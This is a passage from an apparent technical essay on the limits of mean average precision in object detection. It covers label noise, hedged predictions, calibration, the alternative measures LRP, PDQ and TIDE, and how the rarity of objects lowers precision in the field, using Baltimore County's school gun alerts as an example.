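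In *Label Convergence*, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2024) measured this kind of disagreement in mAP. They used 5,000 LVIS images that two people had labelled under the same instructions, and scored one person's boxes against the other's as if a detector had produced them. The mAP@50:95 was between 62.6 and 67.5. Co-DETR, a leading detector at the time, scored 66.8 on the same images. In one photograph, the two annotators disagreed about whether a cupboard included its drawer and whether two adjoining cupboards were one object or two. For chest X-rays labelled by radiologists, a rougher estimate of agreement was only 44 to 50, even at a lenient IoU threshold of 0.4.

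Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst interpret their range as an upper limit on what any detector can score, but a detector could exceed it. People don't attach confidence scores to their boxes, so every human box got the same score of 0.99. A detector can rank its doubtful boxes last, where they lower AP less. It can also learn the habits of whichever annotators labelled most of the images, and agree with the labels more closely than a second person would. This is one reason to be careful with claims that a detector has reached human level on a benchmark.

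### Whether comparisons survive

Label errors don't matter much when mAP is used only to choose between detectors, provided the errors have nothing to do with how the detectors differ. Every candidate is scored against the same wrong labels, so all the scores are off by similar amounts and the better detector still comes first.

Penquitt and colleagues describe the order of detectors on COCO as "largely stable". Only two neighbouring pairs in their table change places. YOLOv8 overtakes RT-DETR, which had led by 0.7 points, and YOLO-World overtakes Faster R-CNN, which had led by 2.6. The results are similar for the five YOLOv8 sizes trained on the new mine labels. On the Italian test images, the smallest came last under both sets of test labels. The medium one came first under the new labels and fourth under the old ones, but the top four were within a point of each other under the new labels.

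The defence fails when the errors favour one kind of detector. Singh and colleagues found that COCO's coarse outlines had hidden the advantage of models that draw sharper outlines. Cascade ViTDet-L led Mask2Former Swin-L by 50.0 to 49.7 on the old labels but trailed it by 55.4 to 56.4 on the new ones. The new outlines came partly from another model, so they could carry their own bias, although people checked them. The defence also fails when the detectors were trained on different labels, as Zimmermann's two Faster R-CNNs and the KITTI results show. Swapped class codes can also change the ranking. Among the YOLOv8 models trained on the old mine labels, the smallest ranked first on the US images and the largest last, but correcting the codes moved the smallest to fourth and the largest to third.

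A lead of five points on COCO between detectors trained on the same labels is therefore probably real. A lead of one point may come from the labels, and the latest rise of 0.12 in COCO's record is much too small to show that detectors improved. The defence also applies only to the ranking of detectors, not to their scores. In SULAND, the choice of test labels alone could halve the score.

### Label differences in field tests

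Testing a detector at a new site usually means using new images and new annotators, and either can lower the score. With the old SULAND labels, YOLOv8's average score fell from 69.4 in Italy to 10.1 in the United States, a 59-point drop that looks like a complete failure at the new site. About 25 of those points came from the swapped class codes. With the new labels for both training and testing, the drop was still 45 points, so most of the drop was real, but a team that trusted the first figure might have given up on detectors worth improving.

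Labelling rules often differ in less obvious ways. *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (2025) describes how the annotators of three street-scene datasets, Cityscapes, Waymo and nuImages, followed different conventions. Its method converts one dataset's labels to another's conventions before training, which improved AP by 4.2 points in one test and 4.8 in another. These gains came from better training data, so they only suggest how large the effect on a test score might be. Zimmermann's experiment measured that effect directly, though for a milder change in rules. The Faster R-CNN trained on COCO lost 1.2 points when it was tested against Sama's labels for the same photographs.

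A team can separate the effect of different labels from the effect of a new site by relabelling some of the original test images under the rules it uses in the field. The images stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the labels, and the rest of the drop comes from the new site. It helps to write those rules down first, including how much of a half-hidden object must be visible before it gets a box.

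A check that takes less work is to look through the detector's most confident false positives, since many of them may be objects that the annotators overlooked. When Penquitt and colleagues tried this on COCO with Grounding DINO, 38% of the boxes they flagged at the best cut-off were label errors, and these made up about half of all the label errors in the set. The method beat three others designed to find label errors. It cannot reveal a mine that both the annotator and the detector missed, so recall measured on field images can still be too high. To count those mines, someone has to record where they are before the camera passes over them.

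## False positives that average precision does not register

Even if every label is correct, a high average precision (AP) doesn't show how many false positives a user will see. Some false positives don't affect AP, and detectors that make opposite kinds of error can have the same AP. Both facts weaken the second premise in the argument from high AP to reliability in the field, that a detector with a high score over all thresholds makes few errors at the threshold in use.

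### False positives at the bottom of the list

Suppose 500 test images contain 100 labelled badgers. A detector finds 90 of them, gives each a perfectly fitting box with a confidence score of 0.9, and returns nothing else. Precision is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.90, so AP is 0.90. A second version of the detector that returns the same 90 boxes plus 1,000 false ones scored 0.10 also has an AP of 0.90.

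The 1,000 false boxes rank below the last true positive, so they don't affect average precision, just as the last two false positives didn't in the six-detection example. The two versions give identical results at an operating threshold of 0.5, but at 0.05 the second version reports 1,090 badgers, 92% of them false.

Extra guesses can raise AP even when nearly all of them are wrong. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 badgers with no false positives, and its next 1,000 boxes are all false. If the box after those finds a 91st badger, AP rises by 0.01 × 91/1,091, or about 0.0008. A developer who wants a higher mAP therefore has a reason to keep every doubtful box that the benchmark allows.

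False positives lower AP when they rank above true ones. *Beyond mAP* (Jena, Zhornyak and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with ten labelled objects and ten detections, nine of them correct. AP is 0.81 if the false detection ranks first and 0.90 if it ranks last. *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026) tested the same effect with simulated detections. With n false positives per true one, AP fell to 1/(1 + n), as expected, when the false positives were spread evenly among the true ones, but stayed the same when they all ranked below them.

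The effect is large in real detectors. Hall, Dayoub and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Object Detection*, scored several detectors on COCO's 5,000 validation images, first discarding detections that scored below 0.5 and then only those below 0.05. These are three of them:

| Detector | Lowest score kept | mAP@50:95 | Objects found | False positives | Objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
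| SSD-300 | 0.5 | 15.0 | 8,999 | 4,746 | 27,782 |
| SSD-300 | 0.05 | 19.3 | 21,961 | 324,067 | 14,820 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.5 | 29.7 | 17,390 | 7,728 | 19,391 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.05 | 30.1 | 23,447 | 50,074 | 13,334 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.5 | 37.4 | 24,523 | 20,444 | 12,258 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.05 | 39.0 | 29,922 | 130,009 | 6,859 |

Every detector had a higher mAP with the lower cutoff. Faster R-CNN found 5,399 more objects and produced 109,565 more false positives, about 20 for each extra object. That left 26 false boxes in the average photograph. (The counts come from Hall's own matching rule, which has no IoU threshold, so they differ somewhat from the counts behind mAP.)

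A false positive can rank last among a detector's outputs and still have a high score. Hall and colleagues simulated a detector that returned a perfect box with 100% confidence for every object in the COCO images, plus duplicates of each box with 90% confidence. mAP was perfect however many duplicates they added. A system with an operating threshold of 0.8 would have shown the user every duplicate.

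### Equal AP, opposite errors

Suppose a set of drone images contains ten people. A high-precision detector returns five boxes, all correct. Its precision is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.50, so its AP is 0.50 × 1.00 = 0.50. A high-recall detector finds all ten people but also returns ten boxes around bushes, each ranked just above a different person. Its precision is 0.50 each time it finds a person, so its AP is also 1.00 × 0.50 = 0.50.

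The order within each pair affects AP in a test this small. If each person ranked just above a bush, the high-recall detector's AP would be 0.61. With 1,000 people and 1,000 bushes it would be 0.502, and rounding would hide the difference.

A search team should choose the high-recall detector because it misses nobody. Changing the threshold can't make either detector perform like the other. Lowering the high-precision detector's threshold won't recover the five people it misses, because they aren't in its list of detections at all. Raising the high-recall detector's threshold enough to remove the bushes it mistakes for people would also remove real people.

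F1 doesn't separate the two either, since it is 0.67 for both. A user who cares more about recall can use F2, which is 5PR/(4P + R) for precision P and recall R. The high-precision detector has an F2 of 0.56 and the high-recall one 0.83. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting rip currents at beaches, reports both F1 and F2 beside AP. For each model, the test uses the threshold that gave the highest F2 on the validation images.

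### Hedging

Detectors often propose several boxes for one object. A clean-up step called non-maximum suppression deletes boxes that overlap a more confident box of the same class. Some newer versions instead lower the scores of the overlapping boxes and keep any box that still scores above a very low cutoff, such as 0.001.

Jena and colleagues call the leftover boxes hedged predictions and distinguish two kinds. In spatial hedging, a detector returns slightly shifted copies of a box, and one of the copies may pass the IoU threshold if the original fails. In category hedging, it returns the same box under several class names. For one animal, a detector might report a badger with confidence 0.6 and a fox with confidence 0.3. Suppression usually works one class at a time, so both boxes remain. If the animal is a badger, the fox is a false positive near the bottom of the fox list, where it lowers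 average precision little or not at all.

Jena and colleagues studied models that draw outlines around objects, for which AP works in the same way. In one comparison, changing to a softer form of suppression added 5 true positives and 286 false ones, and the false ones did not lower AP. They also cite a trick from the paper on DETR, an influential detector. Using DETR's second choice for a box whenever its first was "background" added 2 points to mAP, although it made DETR report 100 objects in every image.

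*Beyond mAP* uses two measures of hedging. One of them, naming error, measures category hedging. Each detection is matched to the labelled object it overlaps most, provided the IoU is at least 0.5. Naming error is the number of matched detections with the wrong class divided by the number of labelled objects. If 4 of 10 labelled badgers each have a fox box as well as a badger box, naming error is 0.4.

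Duplicate confusion measures spatial hedging. It links detections of the same class that overlap by more than a set IoU, directly or through a chain of other boxes. The strength of a link, c, is the lowest confidence score along the strongest chain. For each detection i, the measure sums τⱼ × c / τᵢ over all detections j linked to it, where τ is a confidence score. It then averages these sums over all detections. Suppose a badger has one box at 0.9 and an overlapping copy at 0.3, so that c is 0.3. The first box contributes 0.3 × 0.3/0.9 = 0.1 and the copy 0.9 × 0.3/0.3 = 0.9, for an average of 0.5. Without the copy, the average would be 0. The published values are averages over several IoU and confidence thresholds.

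On COCO, these measures ranked models differently from AP. Among models with the same ResNet-101 image-processing network, QueryInst had the highest AP, 41.0, but an F1 of 19.9 and a naming error of 2.64, or more than two wrongly named outlines for each object. Mask R-CNN had an AP of 38.6, an F1 of 41.7 and a naming error of 0.56. A clean-up method that Jena and colleagues designed raised the F1 of another model, SOLOv2, from 21.6 to 45.9 but lowered its AP from 39.0 to 37.4, so a team that chose by AP alone would have rejected the cleaner output.

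Neither hedging measure works on its own. A model that returns nothing scores a perfect 0 on both. Naming error leaves out false boxes on empty ground, and duplicate confusion is computed without the labels, so two badgers lying side by side can be counted as one badger found twice. The two measures can also rank models differently. Mask R-CNN had a lower naming error than QueryInst but a much higher duplicate confusion, 62.6 against 10.9.

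### Why AP cannot show calibration

Halving every confidence score leaves AP unchanged, as the six badger detections showed, but a system with a fixed threshold of 0.5 may then report nothing. Halving the scores also spoils calibration. If a detector returns 100 boxes, all scored 0.9, and 90 of them are correct, halving lowers the scores to 0.45 even though 90% of the boxes are still correct.

Researchers usually measure this mismatch with the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), which *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) used in an early form. The tester groups detections into bins by confidence score, takes the gap between average confidence and precision in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of detections:

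D-ECE = Σ (detections in bin / all detections) × |precision in bin − average confidence in bin|

Halving the scores in the example raises D-ECE from 0 to 0.45.

Correcting the scores can change what users see without changing AP. Suppose a detector returns 100 boxes scored 0.9, of which 80 are correct, and 100 scored 0.3, of which 10 are correct. D-ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. If the developers replace 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.3 with 0.1, D-ECE falls to 0 and AP stays the same. At an operating threshold of 0.2, the detector then returns 20 false positives instead of 110, but it also loses 10 true positives. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) reports that recalibrating a real detector cut its D-ECE from 0.153 to 0.022, while the area under the precision-recall curve remained 0.920.

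Correcting confidence scores leaves AP unchanged only if the correction preserves the order of the whole list. If a detector scores small boxes lower than large ones that are equally likely to be correct, correct small boxes can rank below false large ones, which lowers AP. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) corrects for such a bias, though larger and stronger detectors benefit less. A correction can also lower AP. *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (2026), a study of detectors that find objects from a text description, adjusted the scores of small and medium objects. The calibration error for small objects fell from 0.102 to 0.047, but AP over all sizes fell from 0.500 to 0.476 because the adjustment also moved false positives up the list.

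Recalibrating a detector after training takes little compute. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) used isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve from confidence scores to observed precision. On COCO, this gave a calibration error (D-ECE) more than 7 points lower than that of Cal-DETR, which builds calibration into training.

However, a detector with a low D-ECE can still be poor. A detector that finds one object out of 100, with a score of 1.0, has a D-ECE of 0. So does one that gives every box the same score, equal to its overall precision, even though its scores can't distinguish good boxes from bad ones. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists the neglect of false negatives as a drawback of three related measures for detectors. D-ECE is useful alongside recall but can't replace it.

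### Other measures and their weaknesses

Localisation recall precision (LRP) error, which Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018), in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, introduced, measures the average error per object or box at one operating threshold. Each false positive and each false negative counts as 1. Each true positive counts as between 0 and 1, depending on how loosely its box fits:

LRP = [Σ (1 − IoU)/(1 − t) + FP + FN] / (TP + FP + FN)

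Here the sum runs over the true positives, t is the IoU threshold, usually 0.5, and lower is better. The first section of this account gave a detector's results on ten objects at three operating thresholds. If all its correct boxes have an IoU of 0.8, each true positive costs 0.4, and LRP comes out as follows:

| Operating threshold | True positives | False positives | False negatives | LRP error |
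|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 0.66 |

Optimal LRP is the lowest error over all confidence thresholds, here 0.56. The threshold where this minimum occurs can serve as an operating threshold, which AP does not provide. Oksuz and colleagues found that the best threshold varied widely between classes and between detectors.

Hall and colleagues found that optimal LRP can also fail to register false positives. In their test with duplicates at 90% confidence, optimal LRP was perfect because a threshold above 0.9 removes every duplicate. They object that a robot in the field cannot look up the ideal threshold. This objection does not apply to LRP at a threshold that the developers fixed beforehand. A weakness of both versions is that they give a miss and a false alarm the same weight. The high-precision and high-recall detectors in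 the drone example both have an optimal LRP of 0.50 if their correct boxes fit perfectly. Only LRP's separate components for box fit, false positives and false negatives show the difference.

The alternative from Hall and colleagues, probability-based detection quality (PDQ), scores a detector's output as given. Each matched pair of a detection and an object scores the square root of label quality times spatial quality, both of which lie between 0 and 1. Label quality is the probability the detector gave to the correct class. Spatial quality is exp(−(F + B)), where F is the average of −log(probability) over the object's pixels, and B is a similar penalty for probability the detector placed on pixels outside the labelled box. PDQ is the sum of these pair scores divided by TP + FP + FN. It uses the pairing that gives the highest total, and a pair that scores 0 doesn't count as a match.

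In Hall's COCO test, lowering the score threshold from 0.5 to 0.05 cut Faster R-CNN's PDQ from 11.9 to 4.4, while its mAP rose and its optimal LRP barely changed. However, PDQ penalizes ordinary detectors heavily. Hall and colleagues treat an ordinary box as almost certain about every pixel, with an error probability of 10⁻¹⁴, so each wrong pixel carries a penalty of about 32. If a box covers its object but also takes in background equal to 10% of the object's area, its spatial quality is about 0.04. PDQ is intended for robots whose detectors also estimate how uncertain a box's edges are. It needs the exact outline of each object, or else it treats the whole labelled box as the object. PDQ also does not measure calibration, because it penalizes a false box equally at a score of 0.99 and 0.51. Hall and colleagues present it as a complement to mAP.

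TIDE is a toolkit that breaks the errors down by type. Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, sort every error into one of six groups, and the software then repairs one group at a time and measures how much AP rises:

| Error type | What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of another class | Correct the class |
| Localisation | Right class, but IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | Move the box onto the object |
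| Both | Wrong class, and IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | Delete the box |
| Duplicate | Object already matched to a more confident box | Delete the box |
| Background | IoU of at most 0.1 with every object | Delete the box |
| Missed | Object not found, and not covered by a classification or localisation error | Remove the object from the count |

TIDE distinguishes the two detectors in the drone example by their types of error. Deleting the high-recall detector's false detections of bushes raises its AP from 0.50 to 1.00, so its background error is 0.50. The high-precision detector has a missed-object error of 0.50. Bolya and colleagues start each repair from the original results because an older COCO tool, which repaired errors one after another, gave more weight to the types it repaired later.

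TIDE weighs errors by their effect on AP, so it also misses false positives that don't lower AP. For the detector with 1,000 false badger detections, the background error is 0, since deleting those boxes leaves AP at 0.90. TIDE's error types also don't identify what caused an error. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) found that TIDE's localisation errors mostly arose in the part of a detector that decides the class, so a developer who tried to fix them by improving the part that draws the boxes could be working on the wrong part.

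The simplest alternative is to plot the miss rate, which is 1 minus recall, against the number of false positives per image at each threshold. In the drone example, if the ten people appear in ten images, the high-precision detector misses 50% of them with no false positives, and the high-recall one misses nobody with one false positive per image. Users can read from the plot how many false positives per image they would have to check. One common summary is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine points between 0.01 and 1 false positives per image, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

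This curve depends on the size and content of the images. Cutting each aerial photograph into four tiles quarters the number of false positives per image, even if the detector's boxes stay the same. The summary also leaves out everything beyond one false positive per image.

The badger example shows which of these measures respond to 1,000 low-scoring false boxes. For PDQ, the table assumes perfect spatial quality.

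| Measure | 90 correct boxes | The same boxes plus 1,000 false ones |
|---|---|---|
| AP | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Optimal LRP error | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| TIDE background error | 0 | 0 |
| Miss rate, averaged over 0.01 to 1 false positives per image | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| LRP error at a threshold of 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| PDQ | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| Precision at a threshold of 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| False positives per image at a threshold of 0.05 | 0 | 2 |

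Adding these false positives doesn't change measures that search over thresholds, but it does change measures computed at one threshold or on the whole output. Precision, recall and false positives per image are enough to catch these errors if the tester computes them at the threshold the system will use.

### The defence that AP comes before the threshold

Defenders of mAP can reply that it was meant to compare detectors before anyone chooses a threshold. Oksuz and colleagues describe its aim as evaluating precision over the whole range of recall. On that view, the 1,000 false badger detections should not affect AP, since any sensible user would set the threshold above 0.10. *Zephyron* (2026), a design for a solar-assisted robot, plans to report mAP as well as precision and recall at the operating threshold, because they "answer a different question".

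A very high AP rules out a detector that is useless at every threshold, but a lower AP guarantees much less. If a class has an AP of a, some threshold on the test images must give both precision and recall of at least 1 − √(1 − a). To see why, suppose that no threshold reached x on both. The smoothed precision-recall curve could then be at most 1 for recalls up to x and would be below x after that, so the area under it could be no more than x + (1 − x)x, or 1 − (1 − x)². An AP of 0.984 therefore guarantees a threshold with precision and recall of at least 0.87, while an AP of 0.90 guarantees 0.68 and an AP of 0.50 guarantees only 0.29.

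The guarantee doesn't identify the threshold, and it covers only the test images. The threshold can also be hard to find. *Automated Dislocation Detection in Electron Channelling Contrast Imaging* (2026) trained a YOLOv8 detector to count dislocations, which are defects in crystals, in microscope images. The usual method is to pick the threshold with the highest F1 on the validation images. But many of this detector's low-scoring detections were real, so it counted most accurately at thresholds below 0.025, where validation F1 dropped steeply. Lowering the threshold to 0.015 brought the total to within 0.5% of the true count, but it did so by adding false positives that offset missed defects.

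Detectors can also rank differently at a fixed threshold than they do by mAP. In the apple study, YOLO11n had the best mAP@50:95. At a threshold of 0.05, it found 1,465 apples with 920 false positives, while YOLOv10n found 1,445 with 745 false positives and had the higher F1, 0.78 against 0.75. The comparison isn't quite fair to YOLO11n, because a threshold of 0.05 may suit one detector better than another. *RipBench* avoids this problem by choosing a threshold for each model.

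The reply also doesn't address the drone example, where no threshold makes the two detectors alike, or remove the incentive to hedge. Developers who choose designs by mAP will tend to keep changes like DETR's, and users will have to filter out the extra boxes.

### What newer papers report

These criticisms are not new. AP became the standard measure with the PASCAL VOC challenge in 2007, and the papers behind LRP, PDQ, TIDE and the hedging measures date from 2018 to 2022. mAP nevertheless remains in common use. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) describes mAP and accuracy as the commonly used metrics and lists LRP among several proposed alternatives. *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026), on training drones' detectors without pooling their images, measures predictive performance only by mAP@50 and mAP@50:95.

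The simpler ideas are more widely used. The British wildlife paper reports precision, recall and its threshold alongside mAP, and the apple study adds counts of errors at a fixed threshold. Applied work has also begun to measure calibration. *Benchmarking Table Extraction from Heterogeneous Scientific PDF Documents* (2025) uses D-ECE to test programs that find tables on a page, and *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) uses it for microscope images. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), a survey of detectors in new conditions, recommends reporting calibration error and separate scores for each stage of a detector alongside mAP, because a gain in one stage can hide a failure in another.

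## Rare objects: why precision falls when most images are empty

Some newer papers report precision at the operating threshold alongside mAP. That helps, but precision measured on a test set applies only to images in which the object is equally common, and most objects are much rarer in the field. Half the images in a gun-detection test set might show a gun, while a school camera can run for years without filming one. The argument from a high mAP to a reliable detector therefore often rests on a false third premise, that the object appears in the same share of images in the test set as in the field.

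### The effect of prevalence on precision

Suppose a detector processes N images. A share p of them, the prevalence, contain the object, with one object in each. The detector finds a share R of these objects, its recall, which gives pRN true positives. On the (1 − p)N empty images it raises F false alarms per image on average, which gives (1 − p)FN false positives. N cancels out of the precision, which depends only on p, R and F:

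precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

The formula leaves out false positives on images that contain the object. These false positives matter on a test set full of objects, but hardly at all when nearly every image is empty.

Take a detector that finds 90% of objects and raises one false alarm per 100 empty images, so that R = 0.9 and F = 0.01. Its results on a million images depend on how many contain the object:

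| Images that contain the object | True positives | False positives | Precision | False positives per true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 0.989 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 0.909 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 0.476 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 0.083 | 11 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.009 | 111 |

The detector and its threshold are the same in every row. A buyer who read "precision 0.989" in a test report and installed the detector where one image in 10,000 contains the object would get 111 false alarms for each true one.

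Equivalently, the odds that an alarm is true equal the odds that an image contains the object, p/(1 − p), multiplied by R/F. For this detector R/F is 90, so most alarms are false once fewer than one image in 91 contains the object.

For rare objects, reducing false alarms improves precision far more than finding more objects does. When an object appears in one image in 10,000, raising recall from 0.9 to 1.0 moves precision from 0.009 to 0.010. Cutting false alarms to a tenth instead raises precision to 0.083.

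A precision of 0.009 can still be good enough if alarms are easy to check, though it would be unacceptable if every alarm sent armed police to a school. An ecologist with a million photographs, 100 of which show a rare animal, could find 90 of those 100 by checking only the 10,089 that this detector flags, about 1% of the total.

### How average precision falls with it

Adding empty images to a test set also lowers average precision (AP), unless any false positives they add rank too low to affect it. Empty images contain no labelled objects, so recall at each threshold stays the same. They can add false positives, so precision at each threshold stays the same or falls.

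The table below shows the size of the effect for a hypothetical detector, with its recall and false alarm rate at three thresholds. The last three columns give its precision at three levels of prevalence.

| Threshold | Recall | False alarms per empty image | 1 image in 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.3 | 0.0001 | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.231 |
| Medium | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.858 | 0.057 |
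| Low | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.989 | 0.476 | 0.009 |

If the precision-recall curve has only these three steps, each covers 0.3 of the recall axis, so AP is 0.3 times the sum of the three precisions. That gives 0.90, 0.69 and 0.09 at the three prevalences. An AP of 0.90 means that at some threshold precision and recall are both at least 0.68, but only at the test set's prevalence. When one image in 10,000 contains an object, the best precision in the table is 0.231, and a user who chose that threshold would miss 70% of the objects.

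A test set with no empty images gives no information about F. The British wildlife detector's test set comes close to this, with about one labelled animal per image. At the detector's recommended threshold, a precision of 0.988 and a recall of 0.965 imply about 0.012 false positives per image. If it made the same number on each empty frame, and one frame in 100 showed an animal, precision would be about 0.45. The true figure could be higher, since some of those false positives are probably real animals given the wrong name, which can't happen on an empty frame. It could also be lower, since images chosen because they show an animal are a poor test of whether the detector mistakes stumps or shadows for animals.

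Prevalence can also change which of two detectors has the higher AP. Suppose detector C has a recall of 0.9 with 0.01 false alarms per empty image, and detector D has a recall of 0.7 with 0.0001. If each gives all its detections the same score, with true and false ones evenly mixed, AP is roughly recall times precision:

| Images that contain the object | AP of C | AP of D | False positives per true one, C | False positives per true one, D |
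|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.29 | 111 | 1.4 |

C has the higher AP when more than about one image in 27 contains the object, and D has the higher AP when fewer do. A team that chose by AP on a test set full of objects would pick C, which is the worse choice for a rare object unless the team can check many false alarms.

### Normalised precision

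Prevalence also distorts comparisons between species within a single test set. Suppose the test images contain 1,000 foxes and 50 curlew chicks, and a detector finds 80% of each and produces 100 false positives for each. Its precision is 800/900, or 0.89, for foxes and 40/140, or 0.29, for chicks. The detector looks much worse at recognising chicks, although its recall and false positives per image are the same for both species.

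Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai (2012), in *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors*, proposed a correction for this. They replaced each class's own number of objects with a constant N, the same for every class:

normalised precision = R × N / (R × N + false positives)

With N set to 500, both classes have a normalised precision of 400/500, or 0.80. Normalised AP is the area under the curve of normalised precision against recall. Researchers can use it to compare classes, or datasets if N is the same share of the images in each, without the result depending on how many objects the collectors included.

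The same formula can give a rough forecast of precision in the field if the tester sets N to the number of objects expected in as many field images as the test set contains. For the curlew chicks, a tester with 5,000 images who expected one chick per 1,000 frames would set N to 5, giving a normalised precision of 4/104, or about 0.04.

Such a forecast depends on an accurate count of false positives. A detector that raises 0.0001 false alarms per empty image would average half a false alarm in 5,000 empty images. About 60% of the time, the tester would see none and could conclude that precision is perfect at any prevalence. Measuring such a low rate takes a lot of empty footage, preferably from where the detector will be used.

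### Whether the area under the curve suits rare events

Many researchers recommend the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which AP approximates, for rare events. The usual alternative is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which plots recall against the false positive rate, the share of negatives that a model wrongly flags. Box detections have no false positive rate, but a tester can score whole images instead and measure the share of empty images that the detector flags.

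The argument for AUPRC is that AUROC doesn't show the effect of rarity. In the three-threshold example, with straight lines joining the points, AUROC is about 0.95 whether the object appears in half the images or in one in 10,000. AP falls from 0.90 to 0.09, so the user can at least see that something is wrong.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim that AUPRC is better when positives are rare. They searched more than 1.5 million papers for its origin and found that authors often make it without a citation, or cite papers that do not argue for it. Their first theorem writes the two measures in the same form. In the symbols used above, with at most one alarm per image:

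AUROC = 1 − average of F

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) × average of (F / share of all images flagged)

Both averages are taken over thresholds set at the scores of the positive images. The share of images flagged is pR + (1 − p)F, so the expression for AUPRC is the precision formula averaged over these thresholds.

When two models are tested on the same images, the share of images containing the object is the same for both, so rarity alone gives no reason to prefer either measure. The measures still differ in how they weigh mistakes. AUPRC divides each false positive rate by the share of images flagged, which is small at high thresholds, so mistakes near the top of the ranking lower the score most.

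For example, suppose a model ranks eight images and the only two badgers are in second and sixth place. Swapping the first and second images, so that a badger comes first, raises average precision from 0.42 to 0.67. Swapping the fifth and sixth, so that the lower badger moves up one place, raises it only to 0.45. Either swap raises AUROC from 0.58 to 0.67.

McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure should depend on how much harm each kind of error does. If misses do more harm than false alarms, as in a search for missing people, they argue for giving more weight to mistakes at low scores, where the hard cases are. AP instead gives more weight to mistakes at high scores, and AUROC isn't ideal either, because it weighs all mistakes equally. If false alarms are a serious problem, they agree that mistakes at high scores should count most, provided the user has no concerns about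 fairness between groups.

AP is still often a good measure when events are rare, because checking false alarms usually takes up much of users' time. With 111 false alarms for each true one, users may have time to check only the top of the list, where AP puts the most weight. This reason doesn't apply to the ecologist who has time to look at 10,089 photographs and cares about the whole list.

A second objection from McDermott and colleagues is harder to answer. They prove that if a model is well calibrated on a group where positives are rare enough, the single correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly lie in the other group, where positives are more common. To test how this affects model selection, they simulated two groups, one with 5% positives and the other with 1%. At each of 25 steps, they tried 15 random reshufflings of the scores and kept the best. Selecting by AUROC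 raised both groups' AUROC, but selecting by AUPRC improved results for the group with more positives and lowered the other group's AUROC.

They also trained models on four datasets of personal records and compared groups by sex and race. Where positives were much more common in one group, AUPRC was more closely associated than AUROC with an advantage for that group, but results were mixed where positives were about equally common in both groups. None of these experiments used images, so the size of the effect on object detectors is unknown. In principle, a developer who pools photographs from a wood full of badgers and a wood with hardly any, then picks the version of a detector with the best AP, could end up with one tuned to the first wood.

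Users can't calculate from either measure how many false alarms to expect for each correct detection. To do that, they need the recall and false alarm rate at the operating threshold, and an estimate of prevalence. If testers report recall and false alarms per empty image, instead of precision alone, users can calculate this ratio for the prevalence at their own site.

### Gun alerts in Baltimore County

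Baltimore County's schools use software to detect guns, which almost never appear there. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education examined the system in November 2025, after complaints that it was ineffective. The Banner reports that the software had sent staff thousands of alerts since the district bought it in 2023, and fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police.

Omnilert's reviewers filtered out 96% of flagged objects before they reached the schools, but this has a limited effect when the object is rare. If almost everything the software flags is harmless, about 4% of the false positives still get through. Even if the reviewers forwarded every real gun, they would improve the odds that an alert is true only by a factor of 25. For the detector with R = 0.9 and F = 0.01, that would reduce 111 false alarms per true one to about 4 when one image in 10,000 contains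 the object, but about 4,400 would remain if only one in 10 million did. The checking is also expensive. According to Matthews, the inspector general found that the county set aside $560,000 a year for Omnilert's monitoring service.

These figures don't show that the software is poor. If it examined one image a minute from each of the district's 9,500 cameras, eight hours a day, for 360 school days over two years, it would examine about 1.6 billion images. One false alert per million images, after review, would be an impressive rate for any detector, but it would still produce about 1,600 false alerts. The number of images the software really examines is not public, and neither is the number of guns that passed in front of the cameras, so nobody can calculate the detector's recall or false alarm rate from the share of useful alerts.

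The figures don't show that more than 99% of alerts were mistakes either, although the students' lawsuit cites the inspector general for that claim. The inspector general counted only alerts that needed a call to the police. A replica weapon that staff dealt with themselves would not have been counted, but most people would want the system to flag it.

The alert at Kenwood High School on October 20, 2025 shows how a single false positive can get past several checks. The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the student's hand movement, "including its position and angle", and not just to the bag of crisps. A company spokesperson also blamed the lighting on the bag. According to the lawsuit, the software put the probability of a gun at 90%, and Omnilert's reviewers then passed the alert on. Reviewers see the same image as the software, so they are more likely to make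 the same mistake, and the factor of 25 may not hold for the most convincing false alarms.

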